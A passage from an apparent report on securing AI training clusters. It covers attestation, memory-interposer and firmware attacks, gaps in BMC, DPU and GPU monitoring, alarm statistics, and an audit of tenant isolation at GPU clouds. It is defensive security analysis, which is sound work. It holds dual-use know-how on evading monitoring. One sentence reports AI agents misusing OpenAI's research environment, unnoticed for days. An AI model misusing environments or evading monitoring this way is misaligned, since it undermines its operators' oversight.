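| Nvidia | Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs; Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs | Nvidia for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the CPU | Depends on the CPU's protection |
| AMD | SEV-SNP for virtual machines on its CPUs; SEV-TIO, which can extend that protection to attached devices | AMD | The accelerator has to support matching protocols, and outsiders have published little about its Instinct GPUs |
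| Google | Its Titan chip checks servers at start-up; Google also runs some finished models on TPUs in attested enclaves | Google | A customer has little independent evidence about the TPU |
| Amazon | Its Nitro system keeps administrators out of customers' machines and can sign a measurement of the software a customer starts | Amazon | The customer relies on Amazon for the firmware beneath, including Trainium's |

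Google also rents out other makers' hardware. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, dates its announcement of confidential cluster nodes with H100s to May 2025.

The column on signatures matters most to a customer. When a neocloud hosts Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's signature gives the customer evidence that doesn't come from the host. With Trainium, Amazon designs the chip, runs the data centre and signs the report, so the attestation can expose an outside intruder or a mistake but can't protect a customer who distrusts Amazon itself. The same is true of Google and the TPUs in its data centres.

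A developer that uses all four therefore needs several verifiers and a rule for comparing their answers. If the key server treats every "pass" as equal, an attacker will choose the kind of machine with the weakest check.

### Who supplies the reference measurements?

Every firmware version of every component has its own hash, so the verifier needs a separate reference for each. In February 2026, AMD published a bulletin on flaws affecting its server processors. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists 19 flaws and 39 entries for boards or groups of boards, and gives the fixed UEFI version for each entry. The nine entries for the newest generation have six different version numbers. Boards that share a version number usually have different firmware files, so one bulletin can require 39 or more new reference measurements for a single server maker's boards.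 The operator also has to withdraw the old measurements, or the verifier will keep accepting unfixed machines.

Nvidia publishes reference measurements for its own firmware and drivers. The operator depends on the server maker for UEFI and BMC measurements. If the maker publishes none, the operator can measure a machine that it believes to be clean and use the result as the reference, but any tampering already present on that machine then becomes part of the reference.

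Checking each component separately keeps the work manageable. In the earlier example of 64 possible configurations, four accelerator families with two firmware versions each need 8 references. Eight boards, each with two UEFI and two BMC versions, need another 32, which makes 40 in total. Some security chips instead fold successive measurements into a single number:

new value = hash(old value, next measurement)

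Each combination of versions then gives a different final number, so the verifier needs either a reference number for every combination or a log of the separate measurements.

### The cost of confidential training

Attestation shows what a machine was running when it started, and confidential computing hides the data in use from the machine's operator. On an H100, the GPU blocks outside access to most of its memory, and the CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other. These protections should also stop a compromised DPU from reading or usefully changing the weights, as long as the weights stay in protected memory. They don't help if an attacker gets into the training software, which has to work on unencrypted data.

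Gu and colleagues tested the barrier by reading all roughly four million locations through which a host can normally inspect and control the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and Nvidia had not documented their purpose. Some message headers were also unencrypted, which could reveal the type of command the CPU had sent but not its contents.

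At that time, Nvidia's software could protect only one H100 per virtual machine, which is far too little for training a large model. Blackwell GPUs can work together in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same training jobs on one server with eight B200s, with protection on and off:

| Training job | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
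|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, of which only some are active at a time | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, not from the calculations. Running a finished model involves less of this traffic, and the slowdown was only about 1% to 3% with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which benefits from low figures, but they describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

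If a large run also took 13% longer, 54 days of training would become 61. The slowdown may differ at that scale, because these tests used a single server. In confidential mode, fabric cards can't move data directly into or out of GPU memory. The data must instead pass through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. A common 400-gigabit fabric card can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so exchanging gradients between nodes could take five times as long. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on a whole run, which depends on how much of the exchange happens while the GPUs are calculating.

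A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU and a network card directly, which would remove the detour, but the test system did not yet support it. Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU timing and profiling because these could leak protected data. Engineers therefore have fewer ways to find out why a node is slow.

Nvidia's design has another weakness for high-security sites. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protection. They want accelerators that can block the host's access on their own, and cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the CPU does not need to be trusted. They also warn that an attacker could leak data by combining several authorised operations. Attestation would not reveal this, since every piece of code would match its reference.

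### Breaking memory protection with cheap equipment

A server's CPU encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who could open the server could get around this encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

The attacks exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current server CPUs. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key and can sometimes deduce a secret from them. Intel's earlier design for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte.

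The Battering RAM device, which actively redirects memory accesses, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the Battering RAM researchers work. WireTap only observes memory accesses, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. It extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, for a similar price. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

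| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Read and changed memory that Intel's SGX protects |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU |

SGX protects single programs and TDX protects whole virtual machines. The Intel machine in the TEE.fail experiment had every update installed, and its attestation status showed this.

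An interposer of this kind doesn't fit between a GPU and its memory, because both sit in one sealed package. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's protection indirectly. They used a stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's report and presented it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The software accepted both reports while the work ran with no protection.

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks lie outside their threat model, the set of attacks their products are meant to stop. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM, though it said that an integrity feature on some newer CPUs adds protection against Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how existing CPUs encrypt memory.

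AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), or for an attack of the Battering RAM type, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD does sometimes mitigate attacks outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack, and AMD describes these updates as an extra layer of defence.

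### Why ownership matters

The vendors' position is reasonable for a developer that guards its own server hall. A developer that rents servers uses confidential computing to avoid relying on the host, but the host's technicians can open those servers. Intel advises customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

An attacker may not need to enter the host's building. Ordinary attestation accepts any genuine chip with current firmware, so the attacker can buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use the key to pose as a node in a well-guarded data centre. The security of the check therefore depends on the least protected chip of that type anywhere in the world.

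Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation running a machine should sign a certificate containing its CPU's unique identifier. The verifier checks the ordinary report first, then looks for the same identifier in the certificate. A report signed with a key extracted from the attacker's own server fails the second check, because the organisation has not certified that server's CPU. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine, without waiting for the CPU maker.

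The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for some earlier schemes that use a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent. AMD and Intel have their own ways of showing who runs a machine, but AMD's is for registered cloud companies and Intel's works only with its own CPUs. Sakurai's method covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, which would suit a mixed fleet, although he had to test the Arm version on an emulator.

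These certificates identify an organisation but not a location, so a stolen server remains valid until somebody revokes its certificate. They also can't stop a technician who opens a certified machine, an attack Sakurai leaves outside his threat model. A developer that owns its machines gains the most from the scheme. One that rents can confirm that the server belongs to the right provider, but still has to trust the provider's staff.

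Another 2026 result removed the need to open the server on one generation of AMD CPUs. AMD derives attestation keys from a secret root seed in each chip. In simplified form, the root is seed 255, and the chip obtains each lower seed by applying a one-way function H:

seed(*v* − 1) = H(seed(*v*))

Firmware version 10 receives seed 10. It can compute seed 9 but not seed 11, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware can't pretend to run a newer version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root seed from a CPU in the EPYC Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the root seed can compute every other seed, and so can forge a report for any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

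The attack requires control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, for example through the BMC. A hosting company has both, and AMD assumes in its threat model that the attacker does too. AMD still responded that the seed extraction needed no action because it depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That flaw is in the chip's permanent start-up code, which an update can't replace.

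A developer can configure its key server to refuse Milan CPUs, but it then loses the use of those nodes. Owner certificates do not fully replace this measure, because if a previous owner extracted the seed before selling the machine, forged reports would carry the identifier that the new owner has certified.

Lasting protection against people who can open a server requires new hardware. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that show evidence of tampering, or permanently disable the accelerator when someone opens them. They estimate that built-in changes of this kind would take one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs, and that older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If makers started in December 2026, the change would be complete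 between mid-2030 and late 2034, after the SL5 draft's target of 2028 or 2029.

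## What can operators not see?

Attestation checks a node when it starts. After that, operators depend on monitoring software, most of which runs on the node's operating system. This software gets little or no information about the BMC, the DPU or the data that network cards move directly between machines. Other tools cover some of these areas, but they vary by vendor, and on a rented server the provider often keeps the results. Better records would solve only part of the problem, because hardware faults in a large fleet can look like attacks and are far more common.

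### Activity outside the operating system

A security agent is a program that watches a node for intruders. It gets its information from the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it misses anything that doesn't involve the kernel. It can report an unfamiliar program or an odd login because the kernel starts programs, opens files and handles ordinary network traffic.

| Layer | Where an operator can look | What differs between makers | Who usually has the record on a rented server |
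|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Security agent, system logs | Little, since most nodes run Linux | Customer |
| UEFI | Start-up measurements | Whether the server maker publishes reference measurements | Either |
| BMC | Its event log, its traffic, a direct reading of its memory chip | Log format, network port, default passwords | Provider |
| Fabric | Counters on cards and switches | Google and Amazon use network designs of their own | Customer for cards, provider for switches |
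| DPU | Its own logs and attestation | Nvidia, AMD and Amazon each have their own software | Provider |
| Accelerator | The chip maker's monitoring tool | Each maker has its own tool and error codes | Customer |

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) cites 2019 research showing that some HPE and Dell BMCs could read the server's main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz found that attackers had been hiding malicious firmware, iLOBleed, in HPE BMCs since about 2020. It could wipe the server's disks on command, and it faked firmware upgrades to stay in place. A BMC's event log is weak evidence against such an intruder, who can edit it. Traffic records from the network switch are better evidence because the BMC doesn't control them.

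Those records help only if the operator watches the right switch port. Some servers give the BMC its own network port, which the operator can connect to a separate management network. On others, the BMC shares the server's ordinary port, so its traffic mixes with the server's and falls under access rules written for the server. Many boards support both arrangements, and a software command can change between them. According to Moore, this requires an administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but a less privileged account is enough on Huawei's. Servers can also communicate with their own BMCs over a link inside the case, which no network switch can record.

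During training, fabric cards copy data directly between two machines' memory, a method called remote direct memory access (RDMA). This data bypasses any firewall or traffic recorder in the kernel. The cards and switches count the bytes they carry, but recording the contents is hardly practical. A node with eight 400-gigabit cards can send 400 gigabytes a second, or 1,440 terabytes an hour.

At that speed, the 2-terabyte working copy of a trillion-weight model takes 40 seconds to leave through one card, and the byte counters would show little unusual. The operator is more likely to notice theft at the cluster's outside connection, which normally carries far less traffic.

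A security agent on the server can't list the programs running on a DPU, which is one reason Eclypsium's attack went unnoticed. Operators also can't tell whether a DPU or network card is out of date unless they know which line of software it uses. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists four different minimum safe versions for Nvidia's DPUs and network cards after a single round of fixes in July.

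### How many BMCs can outsiders reach?

HD Moore presented a survey of BMCs at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He runs runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks. His team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to collect 170,869 addresses that seemed to belong to BMCs or similar equipment. A program then tried 63 ports at each address and identified the device from its replies.

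Of the 126,151 devices that answered, 83,659 were BMCs. Another 27,796 (22%) were decoys that imitate real devices to attract attackers. The rest were mostly other remote-management equipment or devices the program couldn't classify. The team ran the same tests on 130,448 devices inside corporate networks, nearly all of them BMCs.

| Result | On the internet | Inside corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
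| Attacker needs no password, using flaws known before the survey | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Attacker needs no password, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Device gives strangers a scrambled password they can try to guess | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The internet percentages are too low because Moore counted the decoys in the total but didn't test them for flaws. Excluding the decoys raises the 22.9% figure to about 29%, almost the same as inside corporate networks. A private network keeps outsiders away from its BMCs, but those BMCs seem to be no safer once an attacker gets in.

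Other published totals differ. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports about 86,000 BMCs on the internet, 54% of them with at least one of the new flaws. That figure probably includes flaws an attacker can use only after logging in. According to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*, the security company Lava found 36,872 systems, fewer because it tested only the port for IPMI, an old management protocol. Moore found 40,634 devices that answered IPMI. Lava and Moore each found about 24,000 that gave out scrambled passwords, so their surveys agree quite well where they measured the same thing.

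The survey doesn't show how many of these BMCs belong to training nodes, and the corporate networks aren't a random sample. The leading developers probably don't leave many BMCs on the open internet, so the corporate figures are more relevant to them.

The team confirmed 123 flaws across products from 31 makers and rated nine of them critical. Exploiting most of them requires a valid login, but BMC logins are often weak. The team found 1,442 Dell devices that still used the default password printed in the manual. HPE gives each server its own password, yet the team worked out the factory passwords of 694 HPE servers in use at 84 organisations. Nearly all were an older model.

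runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to let only trusted addresses reach a BMC and to watch the remaining routes more closely. Moore also recommends turning off IPMI, giving each BMC its own isolated network where possible, and disabling the internal channel through which a server can reconfigure its BMC.

### Crashing the GPU monitor

Operators can also lose monitoring data on their accelerators. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors for other software to collect. On 28 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-47483, severity 8.2 out of 10) that let outsiders crash the tool without logging in.

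In October, Lava, which had reported the flaw, published its findings on exposed servers. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports that four scans between March and May found more than 2,000 servers that showed their GPU readings to anyone on the internet. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and contained over 12,000 GPUs, including models built for large AI workloads. Even without causing a crash, an attacker can learn from the readings what hardware a server has and how busy it is, and so when a valuable job might be running.

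About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages meant for the tool's developers. Enough simultaneous requests to these pages could use up the tool's memory and crash it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), a catalogue entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists information disclosure as another possible effect of an attack. Lava's researchers found the same pages exposed in Nvidia's official, unaltered package, after first assuming that operators had turned them on by mistake. An operator could therefore have been exposed just by following Nvidia's defaults.

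A crashed monitor leaves a gap in the record that an engineer could easily blame on a network problem, though the crash doesn't give the attacker control of the GPUs. Operators can reduce the risk by treating missing readings as an alarm and checking the node through a different route.

A similar tool for AMD accelerators had a different flaw. AMD says a remote attacker without a login could change a GPU's configuration, which is worse than crashing the monitor. The flaw affected only copies installed from a Debian package, not the Docker or Kubernetes versions. AMD adds that data centres usually restrict network access tightly enough to make an attack much less likely. Operators can't tell whether they are exposed unless they know how their staff installed each copy.

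### Records split between provider and customer

Some of the exposed monitors were on servers that customers had rented from GPU cloud companies. The largest group was at Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had installed all 71 exposed DCGM Exporters there. Voltage Park could warn these customers but hadn't chosen their monitoring software.

Neither the provider nor the customer has a full record of what happens on a rented server. The provider usually has the BMC logs, the switch records and the list of people who entered the building, while the customer has the operating system's logs and the training measurements. If a technician uses the BMC to restart a node from a different drive, the provider's log shows what looks like routine work, and the customer's log shows an unexplained restart, one of several that day. Someone would have to compare the two logs to see that no repair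 had been scheduled.

A developer that rents from six providers would need six agreements on which records to share, how fast, and how long to keep them. The records also need accurate timestamps, or nobody can tell which event came first. Sharing records is also risky, because some providers' dashboards have shown customers one another's data.

More control over the machines doesn't guarantee that an operator will spot problems quickly. OpenAI took days to notice that AI agents were again misusing its own research environment in July 2026.

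### Ordinary faults that look like attacks

*SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research study, describes training on "early-life" accelerators, chips so new that engineers are still learning how they fail. The team trained a model with 200 billion weights on 2,048 of them. At first, a cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. Half of the failures in large jobs came within 2.67 hours.

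Meta had about 7.8 interruptions a day while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. The Microsoft team's rate per accelerator was about seven times as high, although the two counts may define a failure differently. An attacker could more easily pass off sabotage as a hardware fault on the newer chips.

Many of the failures had no clear error code. Some nodes stopped responding, and jobs could hang for more than half an hour before the software timed out. Alerts designed for mature hardware often missed these problems. In March 2025 the team needed an average of 26.79 hours to detect a faulty node. By August it had cut this to 0.59 hours with automatic checks, including an AI system that compared measurements across nodes to find outliers and wrote new detection rules. The improvement suggests that operators who work on detection may be able to narrow the worst monitoring gaps on a new chip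 within months.

Faults in the training itself took longer to explain. The team needed 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose three of them, and the last wasted 15 days of training. One was a numerical bug in a standard piece of code, and the other two were poor choices in the model's design or settings. None was an attack, but if someone sabotaged a run, engineers could spend just as long looking for an innocent cause, especially as silent data corruption could also explain the fault.

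To find numerical errors early, the team ran the same parts of the model on the new chips and on an established type, and compared the results after ten training steps. A similarity of 1 meant a perfect match, and the team treated anything below 0.99 as abnormal. Gradients in one part scored only 0.58 because small errors had accumulated, but two other parts failed because the chips generate random numbers differently. Engineers can use this kind of comparison to detect a tampered library in a mixed fleet, but they first have to rule out harmless differences between the chips.

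Automatic repair can destroy evidence of an intrusion. When the system in *SIGMA* finds a faulty node, it moves the job elsewhere. It may then restart the node or, for a serious hardware fault, send a repair request to Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, which takes the physical machine out of service. Between March and July, this cut the time needed to get an interrupted job running again from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. But a restart erases the node's memory, which might hold traces of an intruder. An operator could keep a copy of the memory from a random sample of failed nodes, though this would slow the repair of those nodes. The Microsoft team was also able to build its repair system jointly with Azure, whereas a customer of an outside provider would probably get less access.

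### What share of alarms is genuine?

Suppose a detector watches 20,000 nodes, one of which an attacker controls. Each day the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy nodes, and it has a 90% chance of catching the compromised one. The expected numbers of alarms per day are

false alarms = 19,999 × 0.01 ≈ 200

genuine alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

so the chance that any given alarm is genuine is

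0.9 / (200 + 0.9) = 0.0045

or about 0.45%. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the fleet needs 100 hours of work a day, roughly 13 full-time people, to find one compromised node. Staff who see more than 200 false alarms for each real one will probably start closing them without much thought.

A detector that always caught the compromised node would hardly help, since the share would rise only to 0.5%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of nodes would raise it to about 4%. Combining signals can do much more. If the operator investigates only when several independent detectors, each as good as the first, flag the same node on the same day, the numbers become:

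| Detectors that must agree | False alarms per day | Chance of catching the compromised node | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 73% | 97% |

Requiring more detectors to agree also raises the chance of missing the attack, from 10% with one detector to 27% with three. The table's figures hold only if healthy nodes trigger the detectors independently, but real faults often trigger more than one detector. An overheating GPU, for example, may run slowly and produce errors at the same time. If the second detector also fires on one in ten of the first detector's false alarms, there are 20 false alarms a day instead of two, and only about 4% of alarms are genuine.

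The signals also have to be outside the attacker's control. An attacker who controls a node's operating system can falsify every measurement that passes through it, so three detectors that read the same system log may all miss the attack. The operator learns more by combining sources on separate hardware, such as the security agent's report, the switch's byte counts and the BMC's power readings.

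Mixed fleets need separate alarm thresholds for new and mature hardware. If 2,000 nodes with a new chip have a daily false alarm rate of 5%, they produce 100 false alarms a day, the same number as 10,000 mature nodes with a rate of 1%. Loosening the threshold for the whole fleet would reduce false alarms from the new nodes but also hide attacks on the mature ones.

### NIST's guidance for large computing sites

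NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata et al., 2026), published in final form on 4 May, covers the kind of large computing systems that train AI models. It starts from NIST's standard list of security measures for systems of moderate importance and adapts 60 of them so that they don't slow large computing systems down too much.

The draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) shows how they make this trade-off. It divides a site into four zones for user login, management, compute nodes and storage. Only administrators may enter the management zone, and they must use an approved route separate from the one users take. Users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them.

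For logging, the management zone has the highest priority, followed by the login zone. Storage and compute nodes come last, because thousands of nodes working on one job can all record the same event. If each of 20,000 nodes wrote a gigabyte of logs a day, the central log store would receive 20 terabytes a day. The draft also warns against saving space by dropping records of administrators' actions, since losing these may be more dangerous than losing others. Nodes without drives need special attention because they have nowhere to keep their records if the central log store fails.

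This order makes sense for a site where the main concern is stolen administrator accounts. It fits AI training less well because the model itself is on the compute nodes. A developer would probably want fuller records from at least some of those nodes, and the guidance allows operators to adapt the order.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large data flows can overwhelm ordinary network monitoring tools. They suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic at the site's entrance so that the original isn't delayed. They write that "encrypting traffic over internal connections may not be practical at this time" and that private networks can substitute for encryption. They recommend that people use a second proof of identity when they first log in, but would let nodes then connect to each other without one. PyTorch's tools also depend on a closed internal network.

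The draft says that if a site has identical nodes, scanning one of them for known flaws may be enough. This works for flaws that come with the software, since every copy has them. It wouldn't find a node that an intruder has altered, and in a mixed fleet the operator first has to establish which nodes are identical. The draft recommends taking inventory of hardware when nodes are idle or "out-of-band", which usually means through the BMC. An operator who uses the BMC should check at least some of the results against another source, because a compromised BMC can report false information about the machine it manages.

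## How well are customers on rented clusters kept apart?

Some providers separate their customers well, but others have made mistakes that would let one customer read another's data or run code on another's machine. The best evidence is an audit of 32 rented clusters, published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026. Most of the problems it found came from old software and wrong settings, and providers could fix them with methods that were already public.

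Several layers of hardware and software can separate the customers, or tenants, of a shared provider. A single mistake does the most harm where the provider relies on only one layer. Leading developers avoid some of the risk by renting whole machines, but they still depend on networks, DPUs and firmware that the provider controls.

### The layers between tenants

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so that the program appears to have a computer to itself. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel, or in the privileged software that starts containers, can give a customer control of the machine and everything on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a customer would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among virtual machines, to reach another customer. Such flaws exist but are rarer.

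A tenant who rents a whole machine, known as bare metal, doesn't share it with other tenants. But the tenant also gets administrator rights on the physical hardware, which can give them access to the DPU and other firmware.

Customers who rent whole machines still share networks with other customers. According to Nvidia, clusters built on its hardware use three separate systems to keep tenants apart: DPUs on the ordinary Ethernet network, a fabric manager on InfiniBand (a type of network common in training clusters), and another program on the direct links between GPUs. A provider can misconfigure one of these systems even if it sets up the others correctly.

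| Layer | What it separates | What can happen if it is the only barrier and it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs on one machine | A tenant controls the machine and every neighbour on it |
| Virtual machine | Operating systems on one machine | The same, though the necessary flaws are harder to find |
| Whole machine | Hardware | A tenant reaches other machines over a shared network, or leaves altered firmware for the next tenant |
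| Network partition | Traffic between machines | One wrong setting exposes machines to every tenant on the network |
| Storage permissions | Files, including checkpoints | A tenant copies or replaces another's model |
| DPU | Virtual networks and firewall rules | A tenant changes the rules that confine it |

A second layer helps most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose a provider has an unfixed container flaw 10% of the time and an unfixed hypervisor flaw 2% of the time. If the two are unrelated, both are open at once only

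0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002

or 0.2% of the time. But a provider that is slow to fix one is probably slow to fix the other. If the hypervisor flaw is open 10% of the time when the container flaw is, the figure rises to 1%. That is five times as high, but still a tenth of the figure for containers alone.

### What the audit found

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. Working as ordinary customers, they compared driver, container software and firmware versions with the minimum safe versions in public bulletins. They also checked which other machines and data they could see, and interviewed providers and their customers about how the systems were designed. They used only flaws that others had already published, some more than three years old. The audit therefore tests whether providers take well-known precautions, and an attacker with a new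 flaw could do more.

The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. In 2025 the security company Wiz found that one of the toolkit's helper programs, which runs with full rights on the host, accepted settings from the container. A tenant could use this flaw to take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10 and dates Nvidia's bulletin to July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News (2025). Many of those probably had no outside tenants sharing a machine, so fewer were open to an attack by one customer on another.

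A year later, Nanos and colleagues could still escape from containers at several providers. Each escape gave them control of the virtual machine around the container, and they did not try to go further. The virtual machine kept an old container flaw from immediately exposing the whole server. Wiz, which had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, advises against using containers as the only barrier. A provider can install the fixed toolkit and give each tenant its own virtual machine or server.

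**Network keys left at defaults.** InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys. As Oracle explains, a partition key is a 16-bit label in each packet that identifies the packet's partition. It is not a password and does not encrypt anything. Every device also belongs to a default partition, through which the management software reaches it. According to Nvidia's *Practical Guidelines*, nodes start as full members of that partition, and operators should reduce them to limited members, which can communicate with the management software but not with each other.

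One provider had created a separate partition for the auditors but left the default one active, so the auditors could see 532 hostnames and endpoints on the fabric. Some of these revealed other customers' names. The auditors stopped there, so this case shows a missing barrier and leaked names but no access to anyone's data. They told the provider to remove the default partition key and change a second key that protects the fabric's directory of devices.

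At another provider, the auditors' four nodes could not reach each other over the fabric, but could find 80 nodes on it. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished preparing them. A single login key also gave the provider administrator access to every node in the cluster, so anyone who stole that key would have had the same access.

Nvidia acknowledges that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized", which it attributes to operators knowing Ethernet better. The defaults are probably another reason, since Oracle writes that it had to add controls that InfiniBand "wasn’t built to provide out of the box" to protect against tenants with administrator rights. Nvidia's management software now offers preset profiles for shared clouds, which cut set-up from hours or days to minutes, and a tool that checks for wrong settings.

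A third provider gave the auditors a monitoring dashboard that showed another customer's machine next to their own four nodes. After the provider corrected the display, the auditors found that the dashboard fetched its data with a credential that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so it kept tenants' data apart only by limiting what it displayed.

The exposed tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. An attacker could have seen how busy each tenant's GPUs were, its project names and how much storage it used. These data could show who was training something large and when, though they would not include a model's weights. To fix this, a provider has to give each tenant a credential that the database itself limits to that tenant's records.

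The most serious case involved several errors at a provider that used vCluster, an open-source tool that gives each tenant its own control software for Kubernetes. The provider had chosen a setting that still runs different tenants' programs on the same machines. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. The rules for blocking traffic between tenants did not work properly, and the program that manages each node was reachable from the public internet.

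Together these errors gave Nanos and colleagues three possible ways to reach another tenant. In one afternoon, they turned one of these into a working attack and used it to run code in a second tenant account, which they also owned. On a training cluster, an attacker with this access could target another tenant's credentials and checkpoints.

A real tenant on that cluster ran a paid AI model service for the public. An intruder could have read its users' prompts or changed the models' answers. Some people let coding agents run commands without asking first, so a changed answer could also have made an agent run an attacker's command on a user's own computer. The cluster's provider took a few months to fix the problem, mostly by updating vCluster and following vCluster's instructions.

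vCluster, the company behind the tool, confirms the main facts in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). In its documentation, the company tells providers to give outside customers "private nodes", which tenants don't share, and it helped this provider move to a safer design. It adds that CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, once used shared nodes too, and needed years and a large team to build a replacement. vCluster says a provider can now do the same in days with its software, though this claim also promotes its product.

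### How much the audit proves

SemiAnalysis sells research on cloud companies and ranks them, so it benefits when an alarming report attracts readers. It also has power over the companies it tests. When a provider was slow to respond or hostile, Nanos and colleagues told its customers and investors about the findings. Providers also use good ratings in their marketing, as CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) shows, so they have reason to cooperate and avoid a public argument.

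Most of the results are anonymous, and the audit doesn't give the number of providers that failed each test, so readers can't calculate from it how common these mistakes are. The 25 providers are also not a random sample. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the SemiAnalysis ratings that followed in September, covers 77 providers and counts 323 in the whole market. The audit shows that serious mistakes occur at companies with real customers, but not that an attacker has exploited them.

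Others can repeat part of the audit, because SemiAnalysis has published its list of minimum versions and a program that checks a machine against it. vCluster's account also supports the worst finding, but this support is not fully independent because SemiAnalysis's rating criteria recommend "vCluster or similar isolation", as vCluster points out in its publicity.

No audited provider appears to have published a detailed reply. Nanos and colleagues report that one provider's marketing team privately asked them twice to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints, because it could damage the brand. The team also said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The exchange apparently concerns the fabric with 532 visible endpoints, which the auditors had tested in November 2025. If so, the provider had corrected the fault behind the audit's most striking number months before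 the main tests began.

A large buyer has given a similar account. Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November that he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of how to isolate tenants or secure a building. According to Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, Wendell considered only one of the neoclouds he evaluated to be safe enough for customers' work. Prior believes this was Nebius, which Databricks uses. Wendell had reason to look closely, but he posted an opinion on social media and published no tests that others could check.

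Outside researchers have little financial incentive to look for such faults. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays people who report flaws, whereas Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious ones.

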